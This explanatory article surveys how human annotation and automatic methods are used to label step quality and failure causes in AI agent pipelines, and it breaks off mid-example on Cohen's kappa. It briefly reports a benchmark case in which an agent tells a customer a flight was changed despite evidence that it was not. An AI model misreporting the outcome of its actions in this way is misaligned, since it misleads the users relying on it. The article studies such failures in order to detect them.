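# Human annotation as ground truth for judging the parts of an AI pipeline

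## Quality, importance and ground truth in an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline produces its output through several components working in sequence or together. A component can be a call to a large language model (LLM), a retrieved document, a tool, or an agent, which is a model that picks its own next action. Engineers also use the term "compound AI systems", which Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, in *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, describe as combinations of interacting models, retrievers and external tools. Developers who want to improve such a system need to know how well each component worked and how much it mattered to the result. Sometimes a program can check this. Where none can, people read the output and judge it, and developers treat that judgment as the correct answer when they measure anything else.

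### A research assistant with five components

A hypothetical research assistant that answers questions from the web might have five parts. A planner splits the question into smaller tasks, a search tool finds pages, a page reader extracts facts from them, a calculator does the arithmetic and a writer composes the answer. Real systems are similar. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes an orchestrator that plans, several readers that work in parallel, an aggregator that merges their notes and a writer that produces a report with citations. The pipeline in *DiffResearch* (2026) classifies the user's intent, rewords the query, plans, retrieves and writes, with an optional sixth stage that judges the result.

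A run is the system's whole attempt at one request, and a step is one action by one component during a run. The assistant takes 20 steps per request and serves 10,000 requests a day, so it takes 200,000 steps a day. A trace is the full record of the steps in one run. *Trace grading*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, lists decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps as parts of a trace. Other authors call the same record a transcript or a trajectory.

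Researchers partly choose where one step ends and the next begins. In *Failure as a Process*, a study of coding agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) count each turn of the agent as a step, with one piece of reasoning and one action. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the raw logs of research agents too long and too full of retries to compare directly, so they grouped the log entries into stretches that share a local aim, such as checking one source. Runs in their benchmark average about 12 stretches. A label on a stretch covers several actions, so readers need to know the unit to interpret the label.

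Judging only the final answer would be simpler, but it wouldn't show how well each part of the pipeline worked. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own pipeline of eight agents. Each agent uses the previous one's output, so no measure of what the user received can show which agent caused a good or bad result. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that runs ending in the same answer can contain useful, redundant or misdirected tool calls, and that a run can gather valid evidence and still end in a wrong answer.

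### Quality and importance

A quality judgement is a verdict on how good or correct a component's output is. An importance judgement is a verdict on how much a component or step contributed to the final result, including to its failure. Suppose a user asks the assistant by what percentage a town's water use fell between 2015 and 2025. The town used 8.0 million cubic metres in 2015 and 6.8 million in 2025, so the right answer is 15%. Five of the 20 steps might look like this:

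| Step | Component | Action | Quality | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Page reader | Takes 8.0 for 2015 from the water company's report | Good | High: the answer uses the figure |
| 4 | Search tool | Finds the town's correct population | Good | None: no later step uses it |
| 7 | Page reader | Takes 7.1, the figure for 2024, as the figure for 2025 | Bad | None: step 11 replaces it |
| 11 | Page reader | Takes 6.8 for 2025 from the right column | Good | High: the answer uses the figure |
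| 18 | Calculator | Works out a fall of 15% | Good | High: the writer reports it |

Step 4 is good but unimportant. Step 7 is bad, but it did no harm, only because of step 11. If the assistant had stopped looking after step 7, the calculator would have computed (8.0 − 7.1) / 8.0, and the user would have read that water use fell by about 11%. The misreading in step 7 would have been equally bad, but it would have made the answer wrong. An annotator can often judge a step's quality from the step and its source, but its importance depends on what the rest of the run did with it.

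In that unlucky run, the calculator would also have done its arithmetic correctly even though the final answer was wrong. This is common. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small and now dated model, solve school mathematics problems, and used algebra software to check every equation it wrote. In 67.1% of the wrong solutions, every equation was true. Often the model had chosen the wrong calculation and carried it out correctly. Someone checking only the arithmetic in such a solution would find no errors.

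Good but unimportant steps are common too. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for several tools. Their agents had tools similar to the invented assistant's: web search, page retrieval, a Python interpreter and a file reader. They classed 68.0% of the tool calls as removable, meaning that the agent could drop the call or merge it with a neighbour without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Many of these calls contained no error; for instance, the agent was confirming a fact it had already confirmed. On one question, runs with 15, 3 and 7 calls all ended in the right answer. An unimportant step still adds computation, because its output stays in the model's context and the model processes it again on every later turn.

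Zhao and colleagues distinguish an error, which is a problematic step, from a failure, which is the final outcome, because agents recover from some errors. In a study by Wang and colleagues, annotators examined 2,790 runs by research agents and found at least one error in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones. The second figure probably understates how often successful runs contain a plain mistake, because the annotators counted only errors that affected the path to the answer, leaving out failed searches and mistakes from which the agent recovered. Their labels therefore partly reflected importance as well as quality, as labels in this field often do.

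Confusing a step's quality with its importance can mislead whoever uses the labels. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked four LLMs to mark the first mistake in failed runs of a coding agent. They then restarted the agent many times from just before and after the marked steps and counted how often it succeeded. For 66% of the labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. That step may well have been a mistake, but it was not where the agent lost the task. Shen and colleagues distinguish the symptom of a failure, such as a visible error message, from its cause, which can lie many steps earlier.

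Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a stricter notion of importance, the decisive error, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They define it as a mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. If a run has several, they blame the earliest. Step 7 is a decisive error in the run that stops early but not in the run that continues.

Researchers on search engines make a similar distinction for documents. A page can be relevant, meaning it is on the right topic, without helping the model to answer. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) argues that when a language model reads the search results instead of a person, documents should be judged by their utility, meaning how much they contribute to the quality of the generated answer. One way to estimate utility is to compare the system's performance with and without the document. For a question about the town, the town's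 population page would score well on relevance but zero on utility.

### Ground truth and the people who supply it

Each of these verdicts needs a ground truth, which is an answer that people treat as correct and compare other things against. The term comes from remote sensing. By 1972, a NASA report was using it for the data about the earth's surface that scientists need to calibrate measurements made from a distance. Machine learning researchers borrowed the term and use it more loosely. The ground truth for a spam filter, for example, is a set of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and some of the marks are mistaken or a matter of taste.

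Both senses of "ground truth" are still in use, sometimes on the same page. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that monitoring live systems shows "ground truth on how agents actually perform", then lists the lack of ground truth for grading as a drawback. Monitoring provides ground truth in the older sense, an observation of what happened. Grading requires the newer sense, a right answer to compare the output with, and nobody has written one for a question a user has just asked.

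A reference label is a human verdict that serves as ground truth. The person who gives it is an annotator, either a crowdworker paid for many small tasks or an expert in the subject. There is hardly any need for human labels on the calculator's output, since a second program can redo the sum. But it may take a person to judge whether the page reader picked the right column, or whether the writer gave a fair account of a disputed matter. Several people usually label the same item, because their agreement is a sign of how far to trust the label. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts name the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of 184 failures. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those until all three agreed. The study then judged every automatic method against that consensus.

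An automatic judge is any program that judges quality or importance in place of a person. An LLM judge is an automatic judge made by prompting a large language model to assess an output, for instance by asking whether the page reader's figure appears in the page it cites. A process reward model is trained to score each intermediate step, not only the final answer. It generally learns from step labels, which may come from people, so it can pick up the annotators' habits.

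### Judging offline and judging at run time

People want these judgements in two situations. Offline, developers test or debug a system with no user waiting. They can choose questions whose answers they know, read the whole trace, run the system again, and wait a week for an expert's reply. Judgements used to train a model are also offline. In Long and colleagues' system, the judge scores each tool call during training but is not used when the finished model answers questions.

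At run time, also called inference, a deployed system is working on a user's request, and judgements inform decisions it must make before it can continue. For example, if the page reader returns 7.1 and then 6.8, the assistant must choose which figure to keep. It must also decide which component to trust when the search tool's snippet and the page reader disagree, and whether to retry when a result looks odd. At this point there is no reference answer, and the later steps that would show whether the figure mattered have not happened yet.

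A correct judgement at run time, unlike a mark on a test, has little value unless the system can do something useful with it. Hegde studied a system that flags doubtful answers and tries those questions again. Let *p* be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, *R* the chance that a retry repairs a wrong answer and *D* the chance that it spoils a right one. On average, a retry repairs *pR* answers and spoils (1 − *p*)*D*, so flagging improves accuracy only if *p* is greater than *D*/(*R* + *D*). In the experiment, *R* was only 12.3%. The detector flagged 540 of 1,319 questions, and Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have rescued only about 66. A stronger model would give different numbers, but the same condition would apply.

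Better testing beforehand does not remove the need for judgement at run time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, so assessment has to happen while the system runs. Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,184 failed coding runs. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and half were past recovery by about step 12, but it took until about step 16 for half to show an outward sign of trouble. A judge at run time has to notice the error without that sign, which an offline reader of the trace can use to work backwards to the error.

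*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check the behaviour of robots, argues that people are the reference where nothing automatic exists, because a human verdict can apply to any task and, of all labels, is closest to what the task was meant to achieve. This claim seems safer for quality than for importance. Shen and colleagues tested ten steps that a human annotator had marked as the first mistake, and the agent's chance of success did not drop at five of them.

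Another claim is that human labels are expensive and biased. Labelling the 184 failures took Zhang, Yin and colleagues' three experts 84.3 hours. Zhao and colleagues had more than 63,000 steps to label and thought doing it entirely by hand would be prohibitively expensive. They had an LLM draft the labels and two people check each failed run. This saves time but may bias the checkers towards the LLM's labels.

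The last claim is that people cannot supply these labels at run time. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) distinguishes human-in-the-loop control, where a person acts inside each decision, from human-on-the-loop supervision, where a person watches an automated process and steps in when something goes wrong. For the research assistant, human-in-the-loop control would require people to give 200,000 verdicts a day, each before the next step could start. Human-on-the-loop supervision requires far less work from people, but it leaves most steps without a human verdict.

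## Deciding whether the labels must come from people

Human labels are worth collecting only where nothing cheaper gives the same verdict. Developers have five automatic alternatives. They can compare the result with a known final answer, run a test on it, build an environment in which a rule checks every step, plant faults at a known place, or infer faults statistically from many runs. A developer can choose among them one component at a time:

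1. Decide what the label should describe: the whole run or one step, and its quality or its importance.
2. If a program can compute or test the right output, use the program.
3. If it cannot, look for artificial tasks that exercise the same component and come with an answer for every step.
4. If only real tasks will do, plant faults in successful runs to test a judge, or repeat the runs and compare failures with successes to find a suspect component.
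5. Give people whatever remains, plus a sample of the automatic labels to check.

### Known answers and executable tests

A known final answer is the simplest reference. The developer stores a question with its answer, such as 15% for the town's water use, and a program compares each run's answer with it. This works for questions with one short answer, but it judges only the run as a whole. A correct answer does not show that each step was correct, because errors can cancel out.

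Suppose the page reader swaps the two years and passes on 6.8 for 2015 and 8.0 for 2025. The calculator step then wrongly subtracts the earlier figure from the later one and divides by the later one. It gets (8.0 − 6.8) / 8.0, and the writer correctly reports a fall of 15%. A developer who marked every step as good because the answer was right would mislabel both bad steps. Fixing only one of them would make the answer worse. If the years were in the right order but the formula were still wrong, the result would be (6.8 − 8.0) / 6.8, or about −18%, and the user would read that water use had risen.

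AI pipelines often reach correct answers through flawed steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) studied pipelines that retrieve documents before answering. In a version trained on final answers alone, 40.3% of the correct runs contained at least one flawed intermediate step. When the researchers used final answers to pick examples of good behaviour for training, 19.8% of the examples were flawed runs that had happened to succeed. Picking them with a process reward model cut that share to 10.7%.

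An executable test is more flexible than a stored answer because it accepts any output that behaves correctly, so two quite different repairs to the same bug can both pass. But a pass is weak evidence of how well the agent worked. *AgentLens* (2026) classed 122 of 1,136 passing runs by software agents (10.7%) as lucky passes, in which a weak process happened to end in a correct repair.

A program can also check the steps an agent took, for instance by confirming that it opened a file before editing it. *GroundEval* (2026) favours such checks on the visible trace, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. But whoever writes the rule has to know which sequences of steps are acceptable. Some runs in the AgentLens study looked little like the known good ones but still followed a coherent, efficient path, and a rule that measured only resemblance would have given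 them low scores.

### An environment with an answer for every step

Building a task from parts with known answers produces step labels with little extra work. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with escape rooms for teams of LLM agents. It starts with small tasks that have verified answers, such as a maths word problem or a short program with a known output. It chains these into puzzles and puts one to four puzzles in each room.

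In each puzzle, one agent picks the real clue from among fakes, another works out its answer, and a third adds that number to the reading on an instrument, such as a thermometer or a clock, converting units if necessary. In one example the clue comes to 1,000,016 kelvin, so the agents must raise a thermometer's reading from 88 °C to 1,000,104 °C. The generator produces the answer to each part along with the puzzle, so a program can check every action against those answers. The agent picking the clue fails if it gives the wrong item number, and the agent solving it fails if its number is off by more than one part in 10,000 or its unit is wrong.

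A program can label even planning decisions. In the hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can lock or unlock the instruments for others. There are only 24 possible orders for four puzzles, so the generator searches them all, and a program can mark a choice as a failure if it leads to a dead end.

Ma and colleagues generated 200 rooms and ran five LLMs on them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with and without unit-conversion tools. This produced 5,200 traces with a label on every action. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 30.4% of the failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve. Choosing the wrong puzzle never stopped the agents from solving it, probably because the damage comes later.

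These labels depend on earlier steps as well as the step being judged. An agent that correctly adds a wrong number still fails, because its reading differs from the stored one. A further rule then records that the failure spread from an earlier step. By this standard, the calculator in the research assistant would be marked as failing because of the page reader's mistakes.

Ma and colleagues also say that their rooms do not cover every way of building a multi-agent system. Agents that are organised differently, or that use another kind of communication or memory, may fail in ways that the rooms do not trigger. New LLMs may bring new errors too, so Ma and colleagues offer a method for regenerating traces and do not treat the current set as permanent. Each extension to a new design or LLM needs its own answer key.

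### Faults planted at a known place

Researchers can also corrupt one step of a successful run and let the system carry on, so they know where the error is. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks made this way. Its makers kept a planted error only if it turned a success into a failure, so each label shows both where the error is and that it caused the failure. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses a looser rule that counts the planted step as the decisive error whenever the run fails, which can mislabel a run that would have failed anyway.

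Planted faults are good for testing a judge. *VERSE* (2026) scored an automatic supervisor on 1,354 traces with one planted fault each. The supervisor included the right type of fault in its shortlist 98.7% of the time, but named the exact step in only 36.9% of the traces.

Planting an error in a run can leave clues to its location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads one step at a time and so cannot compare a step with the rest of the run. On 311 Who&When Pro runs by an agent that plays text games, it found the planted step every time. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, read the whole run and found it in 58.8%. In 310 of the 311 runs, the planted step was the last one with any written reasoning from the agent, so a rule that picked that step was almost perfect. Models fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but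 lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

Scores on planted errors may not predict scores on natural ones either. Xu and Gao examined AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both. A word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Both scored 50.3% overall. Part of the gap between planted and natural errors may come from subject matter, since every coding failure was planted and most of the natural failures came from another kind of task.

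The same planted fault can also lead to different mistakes from run to run. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) made an airline booking tool report success when it had changed nothing. The agent may look up the unchanged reservation and still tell the customer that the flight has moved, or it may tell the customer first and look afterwards. It makes the same false statement in both cases, but it disregards evidence it had only in the first. Across all the faults in the study, the agent relied on the false information in 44 runs where contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs.

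Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, set five conditions for trusting a planted fault. The fault must match a documented kind of failure, and no trivial rule may detect it by exploiting how it was planted. Runs with and without the fault must look alike statistically, the label must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. Neither of their two planted datasets qualified. In one, a simple rule detected every fault. For the other, three conditions remained undecided. People had not yet checked either dataset. The researchers published both but gave them no weight as evidence.

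*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) also has mechanical labels and no finished human check. It plants faults in database pipelines. In its main example, a table serves the previous day's exchange rates. Nothing crashes, but the dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. Each pipeline is stored as a dependency graph, so planting the fault determines both the root cause and the chain of tables between it and the symptom. An agent gets credit for naming the cause, and separately for inspecting at least half of that chain. Seven commercial models named the right cause in 48% of cases on average. On average, a model had not inspected enough of the chain in 18% of its correct answers.

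Kwok and colleagues designed a study to test whether inspecting half the chain amounts to a sound diagnosis. Three experts would read each investigation without seeing the automatic scores, then judge whether the evidence was sufficient and whether another path would have been acceptable. So far they have tried the forms on 15 cases with simulated raters, and they write that "the human study is incomplete."

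Their other checks suggest that it matters. The grader accepts one chain per fault, and in 7 of 64 tasks an agent that took a single shortest route to the cause could score below half. They also reran the tasks behind 17 correct, well-supported diagnoses, hiding the evidence as the agent reached it. The answer changed in only two, so the agent may not have needed that evidence. The best model scored 68.8% on planted faults and 97.4% on real incidents, while another fell from 41.4% to 5.0%. The models ranked in the same order on both, but the planted-fault scores would have badly misled a developer who wanted to know how often a model would succeed in practice.

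### Faults inferred from many runs

Software testers have long looked for bugs by running many tests and suspecting whatever part of the program turns up more often in the failures. One common formula, called Ochiai, gives an action the score

*a* / √(*F* × (*a* + *b*)),

where *F* is the number of failed runs, *a* the number of failed runs that contain the action and *b* the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose the research assistant tries the water question ten times and fails six. Taking a figure from the 2024 column happens in five failures and one success, which gives 5 / √(6 × 6), or 0.83. Looking up the population happens in three failures and two successes, which gives 3 / √(6 × 5), or 0.55. The misread column is the better suspect.

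Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted the idea to teams of agents. An LLM first turns each log into a list of who did what and with what result, and groups differently worded versions of the same action. Their own formula then adjusts for some agents acting far more often than others. In one example, the failed runs shared a badly worded web search, and the successful runs used a better one. The method picked the same step as Zhang, Yin and colleagues' experts in 29.35% of the 184 failures those experts had labelled.

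This approach compares failures with successes, so it doesn't work on a task that the system always fails. It also needs a way to tell the two apart, usually a known final answer.

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) tests a pipeline without known correct answers. It uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how an output should behave when the input changes in a harmless way. If someone adds fog to a photograph, for example, an object detector should find no new objects, keep its labels and draw its boxes in almost the same places. SETA runs the pipeline on an original input and many altered copies, and records every component that breaks one of its relations. A case counts as a system failure if any component does so. A component's failure contribution is the share of failed cases in which it broke a relation, and dividing that by the sum of all the contributions gives its share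 of the blame. If 40 cases fail, and the page reader breaks a relation in 30 of them and the writer in 20, their contributions are 0.75 and 0.5, and their shares of the blame are 60% and 40%.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on a railway inspection system with one object detector and five classifiers, on a group of three image classifiers, and on software that reads text in photographs. They knew the true accuracies of the three image classifiers, and SETA's estimates came within two percentage points of them. However, SETA ranked the two weakest, which differed by 0.16 points, in the wrong order. In the railway system, three of the five classifiers never ran, and SETA gave them a score of zero, which here means only that nobody has seen them work.

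Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores are correlations, so a high score does not prove that a component caused the failures. They wrote the relations by hand and may have missed some. Consistency is also a weaker standard than correctness, because a page reader that takes the wrong column every time, however the user words the question, breaks no relation.

### What is left for people

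Some outputs have no single right answer to store. A summary, a plan or a piece of advice can be good in many ways, and judging it may depend on taste or on the standards of a profession. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) gives an example from planning. One analyst blames an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks that starting with code was reasonable. A rule can enforce either view, but someone has to choose which one.

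Human judgment is also the only reference when a run cannot be repeated, because planted faults and statistical comparison both require running the system more than once. By the time a developer investigates, the web page may have changed, the agent may have sent the email, or the provider may have withdrawn the model. A person can still read the trace, but their view of which step mattered is a guess that nobody can test by changing that step and rerunning the system.

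Automatic labels still need to be checked to make sure they mean what their makers think they mean. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does part of this by machine, comparing each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same input to check that the fault left a signal. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) goes further. After planting faults in networks of small software services, it had three engineers independently confirm or revise the evidence for each case, and a senior engineer settled disagreements. The published labels describe what an expert should be able to see in the data, which can differ from what the injection command was supposed to do.

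Those who call human evaluation the gold standard have arguments beyond this supporting role. In and colleagues argue that automated labelling cannot reliably identify the tangled causes of agent failures. They hired three experts after interviews and trial tasks, and had each of them mark every faulty step, explain the fault and describe what the agent should have done, which no planted label includes. People also label the failures a system really produces, in their real proportions, and Xu and Gao's results suggest that this changes which judge looks best. Finally, the output is for people, so it ultimately has to meet their standard.

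The first argument for planted and rule-based labels is that experts disagree. Annotators for In and colleagues differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. Shen and colleagues' reruns also showed that the step an annotator blames is often not where the agent lost the task. Kwok and colleagues add that annotator errors can change a benchmark's conclusions. A planted label exists before anyone reads the trace, and a rule always gives the same trace the same label. When a new model comes out, a program can label thousands of its traces, while the existing human labels describe the old model's mistakes.

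Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of label as one. Some labels concern facts about the run, such as whether the page reader copied 6.8 from the right cell, and a rule will usually settle these better than a tired annotator. Others are judgments about what the agent should have done, such as whether the planner should have gone to the water company before the national statistics office. Planting a fault cannot settle these judgments, because whoever plants it has already decided what counts as a fault.

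### The five components of the research assistant

For the calculator, only the choice of formula is in doubt. For stored questions, the developer can save the correct formula and inputs with the answer, and a program that compared all three would catch the errors that cancelled out earlier.

For the search tool, the developer can list the pages that contain the answer to each stored question and have a program check whether the tool returned one of them. The list goes out of date and omits good pages that nobody thought of, so it is worth having a person review the searches that the program marks as failures.

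The page reader is the part best suited to an artificial environment. A program can generate hundreds of water company reports with known figures and awkward layouts, such as a 2024 column right next to the 2025 one, and check every number the reader returns. Changing 6.8 to 7.1 in a good run tests whether a judge detects the error. Real reports have footnotes, revised totals and two definitions of "water use", so people should also label a sample of real pages.

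A developer can grade the planner with a rule only if someone can list the acceptable plans, as Ma and colleagues could with their 24 orders. Research questions allow too many plans to list, so the developer needs several experts to judge the planner and should expect them to disagree. Repeated runs can at least show which plans tend to come before failures, so that the experts can focus on those.

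A program can check that the 15% in the writer's text matches the calculator's result and that the cited page exists and contains the figure, but a person has to judge whether a paragraph about a disputed reservoir is fair to the people who live next to it. Judging whether a water engineer would accept the wording requires a water engineer.

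## Setting up the labelling and measuring agreement

Before anyone reads a trace, a developer has to decide what one label covers, what question the annotator answers, what form the answer takes and who does the labelling. The developer also has to plan the rounds of work and choose a rule for settling disagreements. These choices affect how often annotators agree, and so how trustworthy the labels are.

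### The unit and the question

A label can cover a whole run, one step or a passage of text. Whole-run labels are quick to give and are enough for comparing two versions of a pipeline. Step labels can show which component needs fixing, but they take much more reading, because the annotator has to understand what the step depended on. When an agent in the dataset by Zhang and colleagues had failed to find something on the web, the experts had to open the sites it had visited to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Passage labels suit long answers. If only one paragraph of the research assistant's report deals with the disputed reservoir, the water engineer can grade just that paragraph.

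Annotators tend to agree less on smaller units. Those who labelled TraceElephant, a benchmark of agent failures, had an agreement score of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the responsible step. Zhang and colleagues asked experts to choose the responsible agent first and then one of its steps, so two experts who chose different steps could still agree on the agent.

The question should ask about either a step's quality or its importance. The page reader's harmless misreading in step 7 counts as an error if annotators are asked "Was this step correct?", but not as a cause of failure if they are asked "Would the run have succeeded if this step had been correct?" Published instructions don't always keep the two separate. In and colleagues describe the steps their experts marked as "failure-inducing", but their guide told the experts to mark each action as correct or incorrect, and to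 mark every repeat of the same mistake. An expert who followed the guide would mark step 7 as incorrect even though it did not affect the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' definition also assigns responsibility to the agent that made the earliest decisive error, but their guidelines told experts to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake. If correcting either a planner's minor mistake at step 2 or a reader's serious one at step 9 would have made a run succeed, the planner is responsible under the definition and the reader under the guidelines. The experts also had to name an agent when none had made an obvious mistake, so every run in the dataset has an agent labelled as responsible.

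Both teams asked for a written reason with each label. Reasons take time to write, but when two experts mark different steps, their reasons can show whether one missed a fact or they would have preferred different plans.

### The answer format

A yes-or-no answer suits factual questions, such as whether 6.8 appears in the 2025 column. On a scale from 0 to 4, an annotator can record that a plan was acceptable but clumsy, though one person's 3 may be another's 2. A rubric splits quality into criteria, such as "gives the figures for both years", and assigns points to each. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator picks the better of two outputs.

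Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared rubrics with pairwise choices by having 51 practising lawyers judge documents for 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as redrafting an indemnity clause in a client's favour. To get a correct ranking that came from neither format, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. On each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored them with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task or compared them in pairs.

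| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often one lawyer put the higher-level document ahead (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A single lawyer with a rubric did little better than guessing, which would put the higher-level document ahead half the time. The rubrics did badly partly because they were too coarse. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the scores were ties. A lawyer who compared two documents directly still picked the higher-level one only two times in three. But an average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, and on most tasks their pooled choices put the three levels in the intended order, which gives a rank correlation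 of 1. The correlation is 0.5 when two neighbouring levels swap places.

Much of the advantage of pairwise choice was tied to length. Always picking the longer document would have identified the higher-level one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. To test the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the weaker document in 300 comparisons to make it longer than the excellent one, and asked lawyers who had judged the original pairs to choose again. The excellent document's win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3%, or 20.3 points above chance, to 43.7%, or 6.3 points below chance. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for (20.3 + 6.3) / 2 = 13.3 of the original 20.3 points, about 66%.

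Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer legal memo often covers more exceptions. But the lawyers preferred the weaker document more often than not when it was longer, so some of their speed may have come from using length as a shortcut. The table may therefore overstate how much better pairwise choice detects quality than rubrics do.

A rubric score also records which criteria an output failed, while a pairwise choice gives no reason and doesn't show whether both outputs were unacceptable. Pairwise comparison suits the research assistant's writer and planner, because the developer can generate two answers or two plans for the same question, but a developer will learn more from a rubric about what to change in the writer.

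### Marking the information that matters

An expert who writes a rubric has to think of every important point in advance, and one overall grade for a long answer is hard to give and hard to interpret. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead has people identify the information that matters and an LLM check which answers contain it. Her tool is for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A "nugget" is one piece of information that a good answer should contain or avoid, a term search engine researchers have used for about two decades.

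An expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights passages or writes notes. In Dietz's example, about the avocado trade, the expert notes a "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". An LLM rewords the note as a question that an answer may or may not address, in this case how growing demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. The LLM may not propose nuggets of its own. The expert marks each nugget as "must have", "should have" or "avoid".

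Before saving a nugget, the expert can press a "Check Impact" button to see which answers match it, with quotations and a grade from 1 to 5. If the nugget is so narrow that no answer matches, or so broad that every good answer does, the expert can reword it immediately. At the end, the expert looks at how the systems rank based on the nuggets and can isolate a single nugget to see its effect.

For the water question, the must-have nuggets might be the figures for both years and the fall of 15%, and an avoid nugget might be the 2024 figure presented as the one for 2025. An answer that reported a fall of 11% would lose points for missing a must-have nugget and for including the avoid nugget, so a developer could see from the scores what went wrong.

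This addresses criteria drift, in which annotators change their standards as they work. The preview lets experts see how their criteria apply to real answers while they are still writing the criteria, before they have labelled a whole test set. Experts also form their own opinion before seeing the LLM's, which makes it harder for them to simply approve its suggestion.

Dietz describes a prototype but gives no experiment comparing its labels with those from other formats. Experts who work from existing answers may overlook information that every system left out. A list of nuggets also applies only to the question it was written for, so it can help a developer compare versions of the assistant on stored questions, but it can't be used to judge the answer to a question that a user has just asked.

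### Annotators and rounds

Annotators need to know enough to judge the task, and a CV is weak evidence that they do. To recruit annotators through the freelancing website Upwork, In and colleagues asked applicants to explain the task in their own words and checked their trial labels for correctness, consistency and clear reasoning. The three they chose had from five to more than ten years of experience in AI. Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their field.

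Formal qualifications don't always make someone the right annotator. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, cites research in which academic and clinical experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified text. If the question is whether the town's residents can follow the assistant's answer, some of the annotators should be residents.

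A developer can also check whether each annotator is consistent. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a study that gave annotators five questions twice to see whether they repeated their answers. If someone gives two different answers to the same question, part of their disagreement with other annotators comes from their own inconsistency.

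Who&When, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues, is a useful example of a full protocol, since it was the first benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, on questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a benchmark of realistic web tasks. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each a team of agents for one question, and these produced 126 of the runs, with 5 to 10 steps each. The other 58 runs had up to 130 steps and came from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents that people designed. The researchers ran Magentic-One on only 30 GAIA questions because its long logs were hard to label.

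The three experts worked in three rounds:

1. The researchers divided the logs equally among the experts. One expert labelled each log and noted whether they were certain.
2. The experts discussed the uncertain labels until all three agreed, without taking a majority vote.
3. Each expert checked another's labels for consistency. Where they found a problem, they discussed it and relabelled the run if necessary.

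Discussion has an advantage over voting because a single expert who has noticed something in the log can change the other two's minds. But in this protocol, one expert first labelled each log alone. The colleague who checked a confident label in the third round could already see that label, so the check was not independent. The researchers published disagreement rates only for the uncertain labels, so readers can't tell how often three experts working separately would have named the same step across the whole set.

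Zhang and colleagues tested whether LLMs could reproduce the labels. They tried giving an LLM the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported an error, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the whole-log method was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and the step-by-step method was best at naming the step, with 14.2%. On the short runs, picking a step at random would have been right 19.1% of the time, more often than the whole-log method was. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, two early reasoning models, were also far too inaccurate for practical use. These results date from 2025 and the models are several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

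### Cohen's kappa

To measure agreement, at least two people have to label the same items without seeing each other's answers. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 steps from the research assistant's traces as faulty or fine:

| | B says faulty | B says fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says faulty | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| A says fine | 8 | 70 | 78 |
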